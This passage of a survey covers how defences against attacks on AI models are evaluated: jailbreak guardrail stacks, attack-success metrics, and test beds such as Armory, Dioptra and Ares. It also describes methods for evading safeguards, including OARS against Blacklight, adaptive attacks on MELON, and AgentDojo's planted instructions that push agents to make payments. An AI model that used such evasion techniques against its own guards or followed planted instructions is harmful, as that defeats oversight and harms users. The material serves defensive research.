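Here D is the set of harmful requests, and Q_{d,n,v} is the nth try at request d with variant v. I is 1 if the judge marks the answer harmful and 0 if not. An attack with more variants repeats each one fewer times, so that every attack makes the same number of queries.

Take an invented attack with three wordings. The evaluator tries each wording twice on four requests, which makes six queries per request:

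| Successes in two tries | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Request 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Request 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Request 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average success rate is 5 out of 24 tries, or 21%. At least one of two tries succeeds on 25% of requests with the first or third wording and on 50% with the second. With all six queries, the attack succeeds on three of the four requests, or 75%. All of these figures are correct, and a paper could call any of them the attack success rate.

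Comparing attacks per run rather than at an equal number of queries can reverse their ranking. Luo and Han compared DSN, which has five variants, with an attack that has one. When each run tried every variant once, DSN made five queries and succeeded on 47.3% of requests, while the other attack made one query and succeeded on 46.2%. With 15 queries each, DSN succeeded on 54.8% and the other attack on 59.2%.

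Their baseline isolates the effect of the budget, because it uses plain harmful requests with no attack technique at all. These are the averages over six models:

| Tries per request | Success on a single try | Success on at least one try |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13.3% | 22.67% |
| 15 | 13.6% | 30.00% |
| 36 | 13.6% | 34.33% |
| 80 | 13.7% | 36.83% |

One simple attack, which dictates how the answer should begin, succeeded on 35.5% of requests within five tries. That is almost 13 percentage points higher than the success rate of plain requests with five tries, but slightly lower than their rate with 80.

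Even with equal budgets, results can depend on the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are. If the answers never vary, repeating a prompt gains nothing. Chouldechova and colleagues found that average one-try success stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, while the success probabilities of individual requests became much more spread out. Two studies could therefore report the same one-try success but different any-of-N success solely because they used different temperatures. Luo and Han fixed the temperature at 1 for the models under attack.

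### How CASCADE chooses a combination

Testing 19 attacks against every combination of 15 defences would cost too much, so Luo and Han narrowed the field in four steps.

They first sorted the attacks into five groups and ran them on six undefended models, with the same query budget within each group. Five attacks went forward:

- Adaptive, which despite its name is a fixed template and suffix in these tests
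- DSN, a set of suffixes built with the gradients of open models
- Refusal, which restricts the style of the answer
- SeqBreak, which hides the request in a sequence of other tasks
- ReNeLLM, which has a helper model rewrite the request

The experiments left out attacks that give the model a persona, because these did worse than plain requests on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

The second step measured usefulness. A judge model compared answers to ordinary instructions with those of a reference model, and the utility score was the share of wins, corrected for length. Within each stage, Luo and Han ranked single defences, pairs and larger sets separately and kept up to four of each. A defence that protected well but made answers much less useful could therefore be eliminated before it was tested against attacks. SmoothLLM was eliminated at this step.

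In the third step the survivors faced the five attacks on Vicuna-7B and GPT-3.5, two older models that are easy to attack and so leave room for a defence to show an effect. The score is the average percentage reduction in attack success:

(1/|A|) · Σ_a (ASR_a − ASR′_a) / ASR_a

where A is the set of attacks, and ASR_a and ASR′_a are the success rates of attack a without and with the defence. The change in utility is a similar average over models.

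Input guards did best in this step, reducing attack success by up to 79.9% with a single guard and 95.4% with four together. The best single output guard reduced it by 70.8%, and the best set of four by 87.6%. No input modification reduced it by more than 30.5%. RPO, the optimised safety text that turned some safe answers harmful in PromptSecurity's tests, reduced attack success by 2.2% here and utility by 16.3%.

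The last step joined the preferred sets from each stage, ranked them by utility again, and measured their protection and delay. Luo and Han recommend three combinations:

| Priority | Combination | Attack reduction | Utility | Size of added models | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Prompt Guard and GPT-OSS-safeguard, then a reminder, then Llama Guard, WildGuard and GuardReasoner | 97.4% | −9.2% | 43.1 billion parameters | 2.16 s |
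| Utility | Prompt Guard and GPT-OSS-safeguard, then Llama Guard and WildGuard | 94.6% | −7.8% | 35.1 billion | 0.48 s |
| Memory | Prompt Guard and WildGuard, on the input only | 86.7% | −9.6% | 7.1 billion | None |

The security option reduces attacks by 2.8 points more than the utility option, but its delay is more than four times as long. A stronger combination reduced attacks by 98.2% but lost 14.3% of utility.

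One result conflicts with the rule for guards. The two input guards in the utility option blocked every request from the Adaptive attack when used alone. Adding output guards can only block more, yet the full combination let through 3% on both models. Some setting probably differed between the runs. The difference hardly affects the recommendation, but an automatic check for such reversals would be easy to add.

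Choosing the best sets stage by stage may also miss good combinations, as Luo and Han acknowledge. A reworded prompt changes what an output guard receives, so two sets that look mediocre alone might work well together.

### The check on newer models

Luo and Han then tried the three combinations on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with 200 harmful requests, few of them from the earlier set. The average reduction stayed high. The table adds the success rate of whichever of the five attacks did best against each combination:

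| Combination | GPT-5.4-mini: average reduction | GPT-5.4-mini: best attack | Gemini: average reduction | Gemini: best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74.0% | – | 99.5% |
| Security | 100% | 0% | 96.3% | 16.5% |
| Utility | 92.3% | 1.0% | 96.1% | 13.0% |
| Memory | 90.4% | 21.5% | 84.8% | 57.0% |

On GPT-5.4-mini, the average reductions for the utility and memory options differ by about two points, but the best attack succeeds on 1% of requests against one and 21.5% against the other. The average gives every attack equal weight, however weak it was without a defence. DSN succeeded on only four of the 200 requests without a defence and on one with the utility option, and that one success lowered the average reduction by five points. On Gemini, the average reduction is 84.8%, but one attack still succeeds more than half the time.

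The two measures of usefulness also rank the options differently. On GPT-5.4-mini, the security option raised the utility score by 1.4% but rejected 7.6% of 250 harmless prompts written to sound dangerous. The memory option lowered the score by 6.3% but rejected only 1.2% of those prompts. A company whose users often ask about medicines or computer security might care more about the rejection rate.

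Both models are small. Luo and Han left out the strongest hosted models of the time because attack success in pilot runs was close to zero, so a defence could hardly reduce it.

### Security, efficiency and utility

In *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2026), Wang, Ji and colleagues tested guardrails one at a time but measured more of their costs. They ran nine attacks against 13 versions of nine guardrails. For security they recorded attack success and the share of attacks that each guardrail passed, for efficiency the added delay and graphics memory, and for utility the share of harmless prompts blocked. Some of the average attack success rates were:

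| Guardrail | Llama-3-8B | Vicuna-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7% | 64.9% |
| SmoothLLM | 30.3% | 53.7% |
| Llama Guard, on the input | 22.7% | 50.6% |
| Prompt Guard | 16.3% | 34.3% |
| GradientCuff, which reads gradients | 14.8% | 41.1% |
| WildGuard, on the input | 14.3% | 18.5% |
| WildGuard, on the output | 15.8% | 22.5% |
| GuardReasoner, on the input | 13.5% | 15.6% |

No guardrail was best on every measure. GuardReasoner let through the fewest successful attacks, but it generates long reasoning before each verdict and was among the slowest and most memory-intensive. Wang and colleagues rescaled each of five measures from 0 (the worst guardrail tested) to 1 (the best) and averaged them into one score. Prompt Guard came first, and GuardReasoner applied to the input came last. Delay and memory made up two fifths of that score, so organisations with different priorities, such as a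 hospital and a games company, would need different rankings.

A guard's position affects speed and false alarms. An output guard has to wait for the answer, while an input guard can stop the model before it starts writing. WildGuard blocked more than 10% of one set of harmless prompts when given only the input, and fewer than 5% when also given the answer. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), which tested six guardrails and five attacks, found the same three-way trade-off between protection, usability and efficiency.

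The share of attacks a guard lets through helps to separate its effect from that of the model's own refusals. Llama Guard, placed at the input, let through 70.4% of attacks on Llama-3, but only 22.7% succeeded because the model refused most of those that got through. The model would have refused nearly as many without the guard. For output guards, the published pass rate always equals the attack success rate because it counts only harmful answers that get through. Wang and colleagues rank both kinds of guard together, which makes output guards look better at detection than they would in a like-for-like test.

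Two results call for caution. SmoothLLM raised the average attack success rate on Llama-3 only because one multi-turn attack went from 22.7% to 89.3%. The average over the other eight attacks fell slightly. On Vicuna, the success rate of TAP, an attack that refines its prompts by trial and error, rose from 53% to 83% with a perplexity filter in place. The filter had passed every TAP prompt, so something else must have differed between the runs, and smaller differences under TAP therefore mean little.

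### When layers fail together

The usual argument for stacking is multiplication. If two guards each miss 10% of attacks, and their misses are unrelated, both miss only 1%. For two guards that see the same prompt, Alotaibi and Ahmed give the exact joint rate:

p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the guards' miss rates and ρ is the correlation between their misses. With both rates at 10% and ρ = 0.5, the pair misses 5.5%. With ρ = 1 it misses 10%, and the second guard adds nothing.

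Correlations of that size do occur. In Yang (2026), *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, two language-model judges each missed 10.5% of dangerous agent actions. Together they missed 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. A judge combined with a set of fixed rules came close to the rate expected under independence. Similarly, *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that errors were more independent between a probe inside the model and an external classifier than between two external classifiers.

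CASCADE's full results contain an example in which the same guard is valuable in one stack and nearly redundant in another. These are SeqBreak's success rates in runs that tried each of its three variants once:

| Other input guard | Vicuna, without and with Prompt Guard | GPT-3.5, without and with Prompt Guard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.7% → 24.8% | 86.3% → 47.8% |
| WildGuard | 6.8% → 2.8% | 15.1% → 6.4% |
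| GPT-OSS-safeguard | 5.7% → 4.8% | 14.8% → 12.4% |

Used alone, Prompt Guard stopped about half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. It stopped more than half of those that WildGuard missed, but only about 15% of those that GPT-OSS-safeguard missed. Testing Prompt Guard only on its own would not have shown this difference.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked a whole stack directly, with an attacker that knew the defences. The stack around Vicuna-7B had seven layers: two filters for odd-looking text, two probes, a guard model, a safety prompt and a SmoothLLM-style defence. They also attacked each layer separately and predicted the stack's failures from the requests on which every layer had failed:

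| Stack | Predicted | Measured | Best single layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven layers | 1.7% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| Six, without the guard model | 47.3% | 57.3% | 64.7% |

Together, the six weaker layers beat the best single layer among them by about 7 points, compared with the 17 expected from the separate tests. With the guard model in place, adding the other six made no detectable difference.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between prediction and measurement to interactions between the layers, but chance in the attack's own search may explain much of it. Without any defence, the attack succeeded on 74% of requests, and the results of separate runs had a correlation of 0.62. By the formula, two such runs would both succeed on only about 67% of requests. Treating those runs as tests of two layers would therefore predict a 7-point drop in the attack's success rate, even though no defence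 was present. The predictions for three of the four pairs of layers they tested were similar, between 65% and 67%. Whether the gap comes from interactions or chance, testing layers separately is a poor substitute for attacking them together.

The same correlation makes it harder to identify layers that fail together. No pair of layers had a correlation clearly above 0.62, and most of the association arose because some requests were easier to get answered than others. Any two defences will tend to fail on those easier requests, however different their designs.

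The full stack refused more harmless prompts than the separate tests suggested. Vicuna refused 8% of them without any added defence. When each layer was tested alone, 60% of the prompts were refused by at least one layer. The full stack refused 83%, including 23 prompts out of 100 that no single layer had refused. The safety prompt and the SmoothLLM-style layer change how the model answers, so each can change the text that another layer checks.

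There is still a sound argument for stacking guards that only accept or reject. On a fixed set of prompts, a second guard can't let more through, and it helps whenever it blocks something the first one passes, even if their errors are correlated. CASCADE's utility option reached a 94.6% reduction, compared with 82.3% for its input guards alone and 83.7% for its output guards alone. The argument doesn't cover layers that rewrite prompts, or account for the harmless requests that every extra guard may block.

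### What fixed attacks leave unknown

Luo and Han chose their five attacks by how well they worked on undefended models, and designed none to get past a particular guard. They reasonably argue that picking attacks to suit each defence could look like cherry-picking, and that running every attack against every defence was too expensive. But the resulting success rates, like those from JailbreakBench's replayed prompts, are only lower bounds for an attacker who knows the stack.

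Some of the measured protection is likely to disappear when attackers adapt to the defences. The perplexity filter, which blocks text that looks like gibberish, reduced attack success by 19.2% on average, but nearly all of that reduction came from one attack, DSN, whose success on Vicuna fell from 93% to 1%. A similar filter in the study by Alotaibi and Ahmed blocked every prompt with a fixed suffix built using gradients, but none of 100 prompts from an attack designed to produce readable text. One of their probes blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful requests, but none of the prompts optimised against it.

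The guard model performed better, but its result also depended on the attack. It let through 3% when the attacker searched for combinations of stock sentences, with a median of 720 candidates per request. When a language model rewrote the requests instead, 19% got through with only 24 candidates. An evaluator who had run only the first attack would have overestimated the guard model, attributing nearly all the stack's protection to it.

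The order of CASCADE's three recommendations is therefore less certain than it appears from the figures, since a knowledgeable attacker might gain 5 points against one combination and 50 against another. Designing one attack for each of the three recommended combinations would test the choice a reader of the study has to make, without requiring all 19 attacks and every combination.

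## Test beds and turn-by-turn simulations

Real attackers have a purpose, work under particular conditions and can react when blocked. A fixed grid of attacks and defences leaves most of this out. Some platforms include more of it, either by describing the situation in which an attack takes place or by letting attacker and defender take turns.

### Armory's scenarios

DARPA funded Armory as the test bed for its research programme Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD). DARPA's *GARD*, the programme's web page, says that most defences worked only against particular attacks and that tests of robustness often used simple measures with little relevance to security. To address this, GARD tested defences in scenarios.

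A scenario is a written threat model with code attached. Armory's documentation includes these three:

| | Aerial photographs | Speaker identification | Video classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's aim | Hide a scene, or draw attention to a dull one | Avoid identification, or impersonate someone | Avoid detection |
| Operating conditions | One change, made in advance, for use on any image | One change, made in advance, for use on any recording | The attacker made the video and can tailor the change to it |
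| Limit on the change | Not obvious at a quick glance; a patch may cover up to 25% of the image | Not obvious to a passive listener | Not obvious at a quick glance, or visible but not suspicious |
| Main metrics | Accuracy, size of the change, computing cost of attack and defence | The same | Accuracy, attack budget |

The conditions an attack must meet depend on the situation. Someone who wants to fool an aerial camera has to put something in the scene before the camera arrives, so the attack can't depend on the exact photograph, whereas someone who makes a video can tailor the attack to its exact frames.

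In several scenarios, the black-box attacker builds the attack on a surrogate model or dataset that the evaluators hold back. For speaker identification, Armory has one model that takes raw audio and another that takes a spectrogram, a picture of the sound's frequencies, and each serves as the surrogate for the other. Holding the surrogate back stops developers from tuning a defence to it. The result still depends on which surrogate the evaluators pick, as it did in the RealSafe study. These tests cover transfer attacks but not attacks that query the target.

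In Armory's own baseline results, the aerial classifier labels 93% of ordinary images correctly, but only 6% under a faint change and 23% under a patch. With JPEG compression as a defence, accuracy rises to 40% under the faint change and falls to 21% under the patch. The documentation calls this a "grey-box" test, but the attacks were built on the undefended model, so it is an oblivious evaluation like DEEPSEC's. The scenario also calls for adaptive attacks, and one of those might remove much of the 34-point gain against the faint change.

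In the video results, how well video compression worked as a defence depended heavily on what the scenario let the attacker do. On 100 videos, a faint change to selected frames (ε = 0.004) cut accuracy from 92% to 0%, and compression restored it to 81%. At ε = 0.015, compression restored it to only 23%. When the attacker could draw a border over a tenth of the frame, accuracy with compression was 3%.

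Later scenarios use videos of simulated streets. Each video contains a green screen, and the software draws the attacker's patch onto it with the scene's lighting, so that it looks like a printed poster. The newer version of Armory's documentation specifies that the patch must keep the same texture in every frame, even as the camera moves. An attack that changed the patch for each frame would score better in the simulation, but nobody could carry it out with a printed poster.

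GARD has ended. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reported that the programme would wind down in fiscal 2024 and that some of its tools had gone to the Pentagon's AI office. The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD that year and nothing for the next. The original Armory code last changed in January 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms.

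In Two Six Labs' *armory-testbed*, the developers direct everyone outside GARD to a successor, armory-library, which specialises in attacks on a finished model's inputs. Ecosyste.ms' *armory-library*, which copied the project's description in 2025, lists poisoning only as planned and records the last change in July 2025. Anyone who wants Armory's poisoning scenarios may therefore have to use the unmaintained original.

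### Dioptra's record of an experiment

NIST's *Workflow Architecture* describes Dioptra as primarily a platform for running custom Python code in an organised and reproducible way. Dioptra's design doesn't start from an attacker scenario. A user writes *tasks*, such as loading a dataset, training a model or generating adversarial images. An *entrypoint* chains tasks together, and a *job* runs the entrypoint with particular settings. To try a second defence, the user changes only one task or setting.

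NIST's *Motivation* justifies this design on the grounds that the number of possible combinations grows too fast to manage by hand. For example, ten attacks, ten defences, three network designs and three datasets make 900 jobs.

According to NIST's *Dioptra*, the software also tracks provenance by keeping the full history of experiments and their inputs. NIST's *Dioptra Components* explains that a job can load a stored snapshot of a saved object. Suppose one job attacks an undefended network and saves the images, and a later job tests a defence on them. A reader could trace the images back to the undefended network and see that the evaluation was oblivious. Dioptra would record the user's choices without preventing the evaluation, whereas an Armory scenario would have fixed those choices in advance.

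Unlike the original Armory, Dioptra is still in development. Version 1.0.0 came out in July 2024 with demos that SC Magazine described as being for people with little programming experience. NIST has since released version 1.1.0 but has yet to add controls over what each user may access. In June 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*, a project list from NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, gave Dioptra's stage as "Preparing Draft".

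### Ares: attack and defence in turns

Ahmed, Vaishnavi and colleagues (2022), in *Ares*, object that most evaluations treat both sides as static. Their platform runs a game instead. The attacker moves first by sending the defender an image, the defender responds, and the attacker uses the response to choose its next move. The response depends on the access level:

- white-box: the gradient of the loss, or an approximation if the defence hides it
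- soft black-box: the model's probabilities
- hard black-box: only the label

The game ends when the attacker fools the model, the defender detects the attack, or the rounds run out. Each side follows a policy that is fixed, random or trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). Ares trains only one side at a time and keeps the other's policy fixed. An attacker penalised for being detected might learn to hide its attacks among harmless queries. The defender has to answer every query truthfully, because in practice it wouldn't know which ones came from an attacker.

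The one published experiment uses very little of this. It tests a *moving target defence*, which picks one of several networks at random to answer each query. The attacker has white-box access and takes one PGD step per round, moving each pixel by up to 2/255, with ε = 8/255 and at most 20 rounds. Neither side learns. Ahmed and colleagues ran 100 trials of each set-up on CIFAR-10 and report the mean number of rounds before the attack succeeded:

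| Network | Normal training | Adversarial training | One of each, chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 2.28 | 8.44 | 5.66 |
| ResNet-50 | 2.40 | 8.54 | 5.78 |
| VGG11 | 2.20 | 8.13 | 5.53 |

The margins of error are under 0.4 rounds for normal training and up to 0.9 for adversarial training. Adding a normally trained network to an adversarially trained one made the defender last almost three fewer rounds. Combinations of all three designs followed the same pattern. Three normally trained networks lasted 4.64 rounds, three adversarially trained ones lasted 9.72, and the mixtures fell in between.

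The more direct of Ahmed and colleagues' two explanations is that the normally trained network usually failed first, and a defender who chooses at random uses it in half the turns.

The other explanation concerns switching itself. A moving target defence should work if an attacker's progress against one network is wasted when the defence switches to another. Ahmed and colleagues tested this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for two changes in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. Two random directions in a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, would typically score within about 0.02 of zero. Pairs of a ResNet-18 and a VGG11 scored between 0.83 and 0.97, regardless of how the networks were trained. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the networks share similar gradients, so a step computed on one also helps against the other.

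The evidence for this is weak, since each experiment used a single image. The text and the table's caption also disagree about what the scores compare: gradients according to the text, and the total change to the image according to the caption. If the caption is right, two changes from the same game would share all their earlier steps, so they would look alike even if the latest gradients did not.

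The round counts suggest that the networks share gradients only partly. If steps computed on either ResNet-18 worked equally well against the normally trained one, the image would be ready to fool that network after about 2.3 rounds, and the attacker would wait one more round on average for its turn, making about 3.3 in all. The mixed defence lasted 5.66 rounds. Croce and colleagues' finding that attacks made on robust networks transfer poorly to ordinary ones could explain the difference. The fact that the weakest network gets half the turns is enough to explain why mixing hurt the defence. Shared gradients are a better explanation for why combining networks with the same training added so little. Two adversarially trained designs together lasted about 9.3 or 9.5 rounds, only about one more than either did alone.

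Ahmed and colleagues suggest training the networks so that their gradients point in different directions. They leave both black-box levels for future work. This is a large gap because they argue that white-box attackers are unrealistic for most companies and that outsiders are the main concern.

### Time to failure as a metric

Counting rounds makes sense if delaying an attack is useful, for example because it gives an operator time to notice it. But the Ares averages, like average query counts, have the fault of including only the trials in which the attack succeeded.

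Take two invented defences, each tested in 100 games of up to 20 rounds. Defence A always fails after 6 rounds. Defence B fails after 3 rounds in 20 games and survives the other 80. The average over failures is 6 rounds for A and 3 for B, so B looks worse. A fairer summary uses S(t), the share of games in which the defence is still standing after t rounds. The average number of rounds survived, up to the limit of 20, is

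S(0) + S(1) + … + S(19)

This gives 6 for A and 16.6 for B. Publishing the whole S(t) curve would be even better, because an operator who needs 4 rounds to react could see what share of attacks would be over by then.

The Ares results also lack a count of failed attacks, so it is unclear how many games the 8.44 describes. In a separate test with the same ε and step size, the adversarially trained ResNet-18 classified 82.6% of ordinary images correctly and 51.6% after ten steps of PGD. It withstood the attack on about 62% of the images it had first classified correctly. Yet Ahmed and colleagues say that in the game, the attacker found an adversarial example most of the time. Ten extra steps would not normally make that much difference. The game may have applied ε to each step rather than to the total change, which would have made the attack much stronger.

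The amount of information an attacker gets each round also depends on its access level. A white-box attacker gets a full gradient and a hard-label attacker gets one label, so surviving 100 hard-label rounds could be less impressive than surviving 10 white-box rounds.

### Defences that remember queries

Unlike a moving target defence, which handles each query independently, a *stateful defence* stores past queries and looks for the long runs of similar images that query attacks need. One of the best known, Blacklight, rounds an image's pixel values, turns segments of the image into short codes, and keeps 50 of these as a fingerprint. If too much of a new fingerprint matches a stored one, Blacklight rejects the query. It compares queries across all accounts. An earlier design kept a separate record for each account, so an attacker could beat it by opening as few as two.

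*Blacklight* (2020) reports that its defence often detects an attack after a few queries. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, repeated the evaluation with six standard attacks and confirmed that all six had a 0% success rate.

In that evaluation, however, each attack stopped at its first rejection. Blacklight rejects queries but doesn't ban anyone, so a real attacker could carry on. The attacker also learns from each rejection that the last query was too similar to an earlier one. Feng and colleagues built a method called OARS that uses this information to find out how different queries have to be for the defence to accept them, then adjusts an existing attack to keep its queries that far apart. The attacker doesn't need to know which defence is running.

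These are the success rates against Blacklight on 100 ImageNet images, with ε = 0.05 and up to 100,000 queries:

| Attack | What it sees | Stops at first rejection | Tries again after a rejection | Full OARS | Average queries with OARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | Scores | 0% | 0% | 100% | 10,551 |
| Square | Scores | 0% | 0% | 84% | 173 |
| HSJA | Label | 0% | 0% | 50% | 27,620 |
| QEBA | Label | 0% | 0% | 50% | 37,924 |
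| SurFree | Label | 0% | 71% | 93% | 1,006 |
| Boundary | Label | 0% | 28% | 38% | 4,262 |

SurFree's success rate against Blacklight rose from 0% to 71% when the attack drew a new query after each rejection. Most of Blacklight's apparent protection against SurFree therefore came from the rule that a rejection ends the game. Detection can also end a game in Ares. A simulation should use such a rule only if the real service would also shut the attacker out.

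The rows don't rank the attacks fairly, because NES, HSJA and QEBA had to produce a chosen label while the others needed only any wrong label, and the query averages again leave out failures. But one successful attack is enough to show that Blacklight can be evaded. Feng and colleagues also tried stricter settings for the defence. Attackers then needed more queries, but at commercial prices the cost was still only $1 to $18.

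Stricter matching also creates false alarms, because harmless images can be alike too. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, hid attacks in a stream of 7,000 harmless images, of which 2,000 were stills from fixed cameras. These are the averages over five attacks on ImageNet:

| Defence | Attack queries detected | False-alarm rate |
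|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, recommended settings | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned for accuracy | 54% | 0% |
| New two-phase method | 100% | 6% |

Most of Blacklight's false alarms came from the camera stills, so a service that seldom receives such images would have fewer. The paper also defines the false-alarm rate in one place as a share of harmless queries and in another as a share of flagged queries, so 42% may not be the share of harmless images that Blacklight flagged.

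The new method first collects similar queries, then checks whether the model's scores for them drift over time. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the scores tend to move steadily in one direction, while scores for successive camera frames should not. Lee and colleagues report that the method withstands OARS. But OARS only targets the similarity check, and an attacker who knew about the second check could try to disguise the drift as well.

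Remembering past queries doesn't help against an attack that needs very few of them. The new method, for example, waits for at least 15 similar queries before it tests the scores. In experiments by Feng and colleagues, a version of the Square Attack that randomly rotated, shifted and zoomed each query succeeded on 25% of ImageNet images despite the Blacklight defence, after about two queries each.

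### Agents that read an attacker's text

The attackers in these simulations all send their own inputs to the model. When a language model works as an *agent*, using tools such as an email account or a calendar on someone's behalf, an attacker can instead plant text for it to read. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues built AgentDojo in 2024 to test this kind of attack, called indirect prompt injection.

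AgentDojo simulates four settings. In each, it pairs every task that a user might set with every goal that an attacker might have:

| Setting | User tasks | Attacker goals | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Team chat | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel booking | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

In a typical case, the user asks the agent to summarise some messages, one of which contains the attacker's instruction to send money or reveal private information. The agent calls simulated tools and reads what they return. At the end, the software checks the state of the simulated world, for example whether a payment went out. This avoids many of the judging errors that affect jailbreak tests, because there is no ambiguity about whether a payment was made.

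AgentDojo reports how many user tasks the agent completes without an attack, how many it completes under attack, and how often the attacker achieves their goal. All three are necessary because an agent that can't operate its tools would have an attack success rate of zero.

One defence has the agent choose the tools it needs before it reads any outside text, and blocks all other tools. An agent asked only to summarise messages would have no way to make a payment. The defence fails when the user's task and the attacker's goal need the same tool, for example when the user has asked the agent to pay a bill.

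The NIST taxonomy lists this kind of access as control of outside resources. It doesn't fit on the scale from white-box to black-box, because an attacker might have a complete copy of the open model behind an agent, with access to its gradients, and still control only one email in the victim's inbox.

The email's author controls only one passage and may never see a reply, whereas someone who types jailbreaks into a chatbot writes the whole request and sees the answer. But the email's author can reach somebody else's accounts, while the chatbot's user can reach only their own session. Comparing success rates from a jailbreak benchmark and AgentDojo therefore can't show which attacker is more dangerous.

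In AgentDojo, the attacker acts only once, before the run begins, though the agent may take a dozen turns. The nearest earlier counterpart is the transfer attacker, who also has to prepare everything in advance. An evaluator who improves the planted text by repeatedly running the same case is therefore testing a stronger attacker, one who can practise on a working copy of the agent. The threat model should state how much practice the attacker is allowed, along with the number, length and position of the passages the attacker can write.

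## Re-tests by attackers who adapt to the defence

An attacker's access to a model is separate from their knowledge of the defence around it. Someone who has downloaded Llama-3.3-70B has all its parameters, but may not know that a company running the same model has put a filter in front of it. Anyone can also read the paper that describes a defence without seeing the parameters of the hosted model behind it.

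In one experiment, *The Attacker Moves Second* varied only the attacker's knowledge of the defence, keeping its access to the model the same. The defence was MELON, which protects agents against indirect prompt injection. MELON runs the agent twice, replacing the user's request with a harmless one the second time. If the agent still makes one of the same tool calls, the instruction probably came from the text it read, and MELON raises an alarm. On Llama-3.3-70B, an automated search succeeded in 76% of cases with no information about MELON and in 95% with a full description of it.

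Athalye and colleagues define an *adaptive attack* as one that the attacker designs after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how it works and limited only by the threat model. If the developer then changes the defence, the old attack no longer counts as adaptive and the attacker has to design a new one.

This assumption about the attacker's knowledge follows Kerckhoffs' principle, which goes back to an 1883 essay on military cryptography. Designs leak through publications, former staff and patient experiment, and a leaked design takes longer to replace than a leaked key. In a defence that adds random noise, the noise serves as the key, and Athalye and colleagues let the attacker know its distribution but not the values drawn in a particular run. A filter with fixed parameters has no key, so keeping it secret can only delay an attacker.

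### Image defences in 2018 and 2020

Athalye and colleagues took their nine defences from the papers accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2018. They included every paper that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. These are some of the defences that relied on masked gradients:

| Defence | Robust accuracy its developers reported | After the re-test |
|---|---|---|
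| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Thermometer encoding alone | 50% | 0% |
| Transforming the image before classifying it | Over 60% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which cleans the image with a generative model | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |

The rows can't be ranked against each other, because the developers used different datasets and perturbation limits.

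Thermometer encoding writes each pixel value as a row of ones followed by zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Because the code changes in jumps, it gives an attacker no useful gradient. The developers built their own attack for such inputs and trained the network to resist it. A transfer attack left 67% accuracy while their white-box attack left 80%, which should have worried them because a white-box attacker has more access and should do at least as much damage.

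Athalye and colleagues kept the encoding when classifying an image but computed the gradient through a smooth approximation of it. This reduced accuracy to 30%, compared with about 50% for adversarial training without the encoding. The network had learned to resist only a weak attack, and the encoding had made it less robust.

Both defences that withstood the re-tests were forms of adversarial training. One was originally reported to have only 16% accuracy at ε = 0.015, because its developers had already attacked it properly.

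By 2020 nearly all developers were testing new defences with adaptive attacks of their own, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined whether those tests were adequate in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They chose thirteen defences from three leading conferences, each illustrating a different idea, and reported the results for all of them. Their attacks reduced the robustness of every defence to substantially below what its developers had claimed. The developers of twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the developers of the thirteenth didn't respond.

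Adaptive attacks weakened some defences much more than others. Odds, the statistical detector that had done well against a surrogate-based attacker with all the training data, was supposed to catch 71.4% of white-box attacks. It caught none of the adaptive attacks, and all of them fooled the classifier. A defence built from adversarially trained detectors fell only from 55% to 37%.

The *k-winners-take-all* defence keeps the largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which outputs are kept, so the scores jump and a gradient is valid only over a tiny distance. The developers ran gradient attacks for 20 to 40 steps, along with a transfer attack that they believed was the strongest black-box test, and reported 50.0% accuracy for the version with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over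 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image at each of 100 steps, and accuracy fell to 0.16%.

None of the thirteen re-tests needed a new technique. Many of the developers' own attacks had failed because they reused a method that had broken an earlier defence, and others because they maximised a quantity that could rise without the attack getting closer to success.

The position in image classification has not changed much since. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes adversarial training as still robust in practice, but costly for large models and effective only against the kinds of change used in training. It concludes that no current defence is satisfactory for deployed systems that handle both images and text.

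### Twelve language-model defences

Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues released *The Attacker Moves Second* in October 2025, and it later appeared at USENIX Security. They argue that testing got worse when the field moved to language models, because developers replayed fixed lists of old jailbreaks or ran standard attacks with little compute and without adapting them to the defence.

The paper defines three access levels:

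- white-box, where the attacker has the parameters and can observe internal states and compute gradients
- black-box with logits, where the attacker also sees the scores behind each output (many other papers would call this grey-box)
- black-box with generation only, where the attacker sees nothing but the finished text

Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker plenty of computing power at every level of access, because they wanted to know whether a defence works at all, not how much computation it takes to break. In their view, a defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of graphics cards isn't secure in the way a good cipher is.

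They chose twelve defences to cover a range of techniques:

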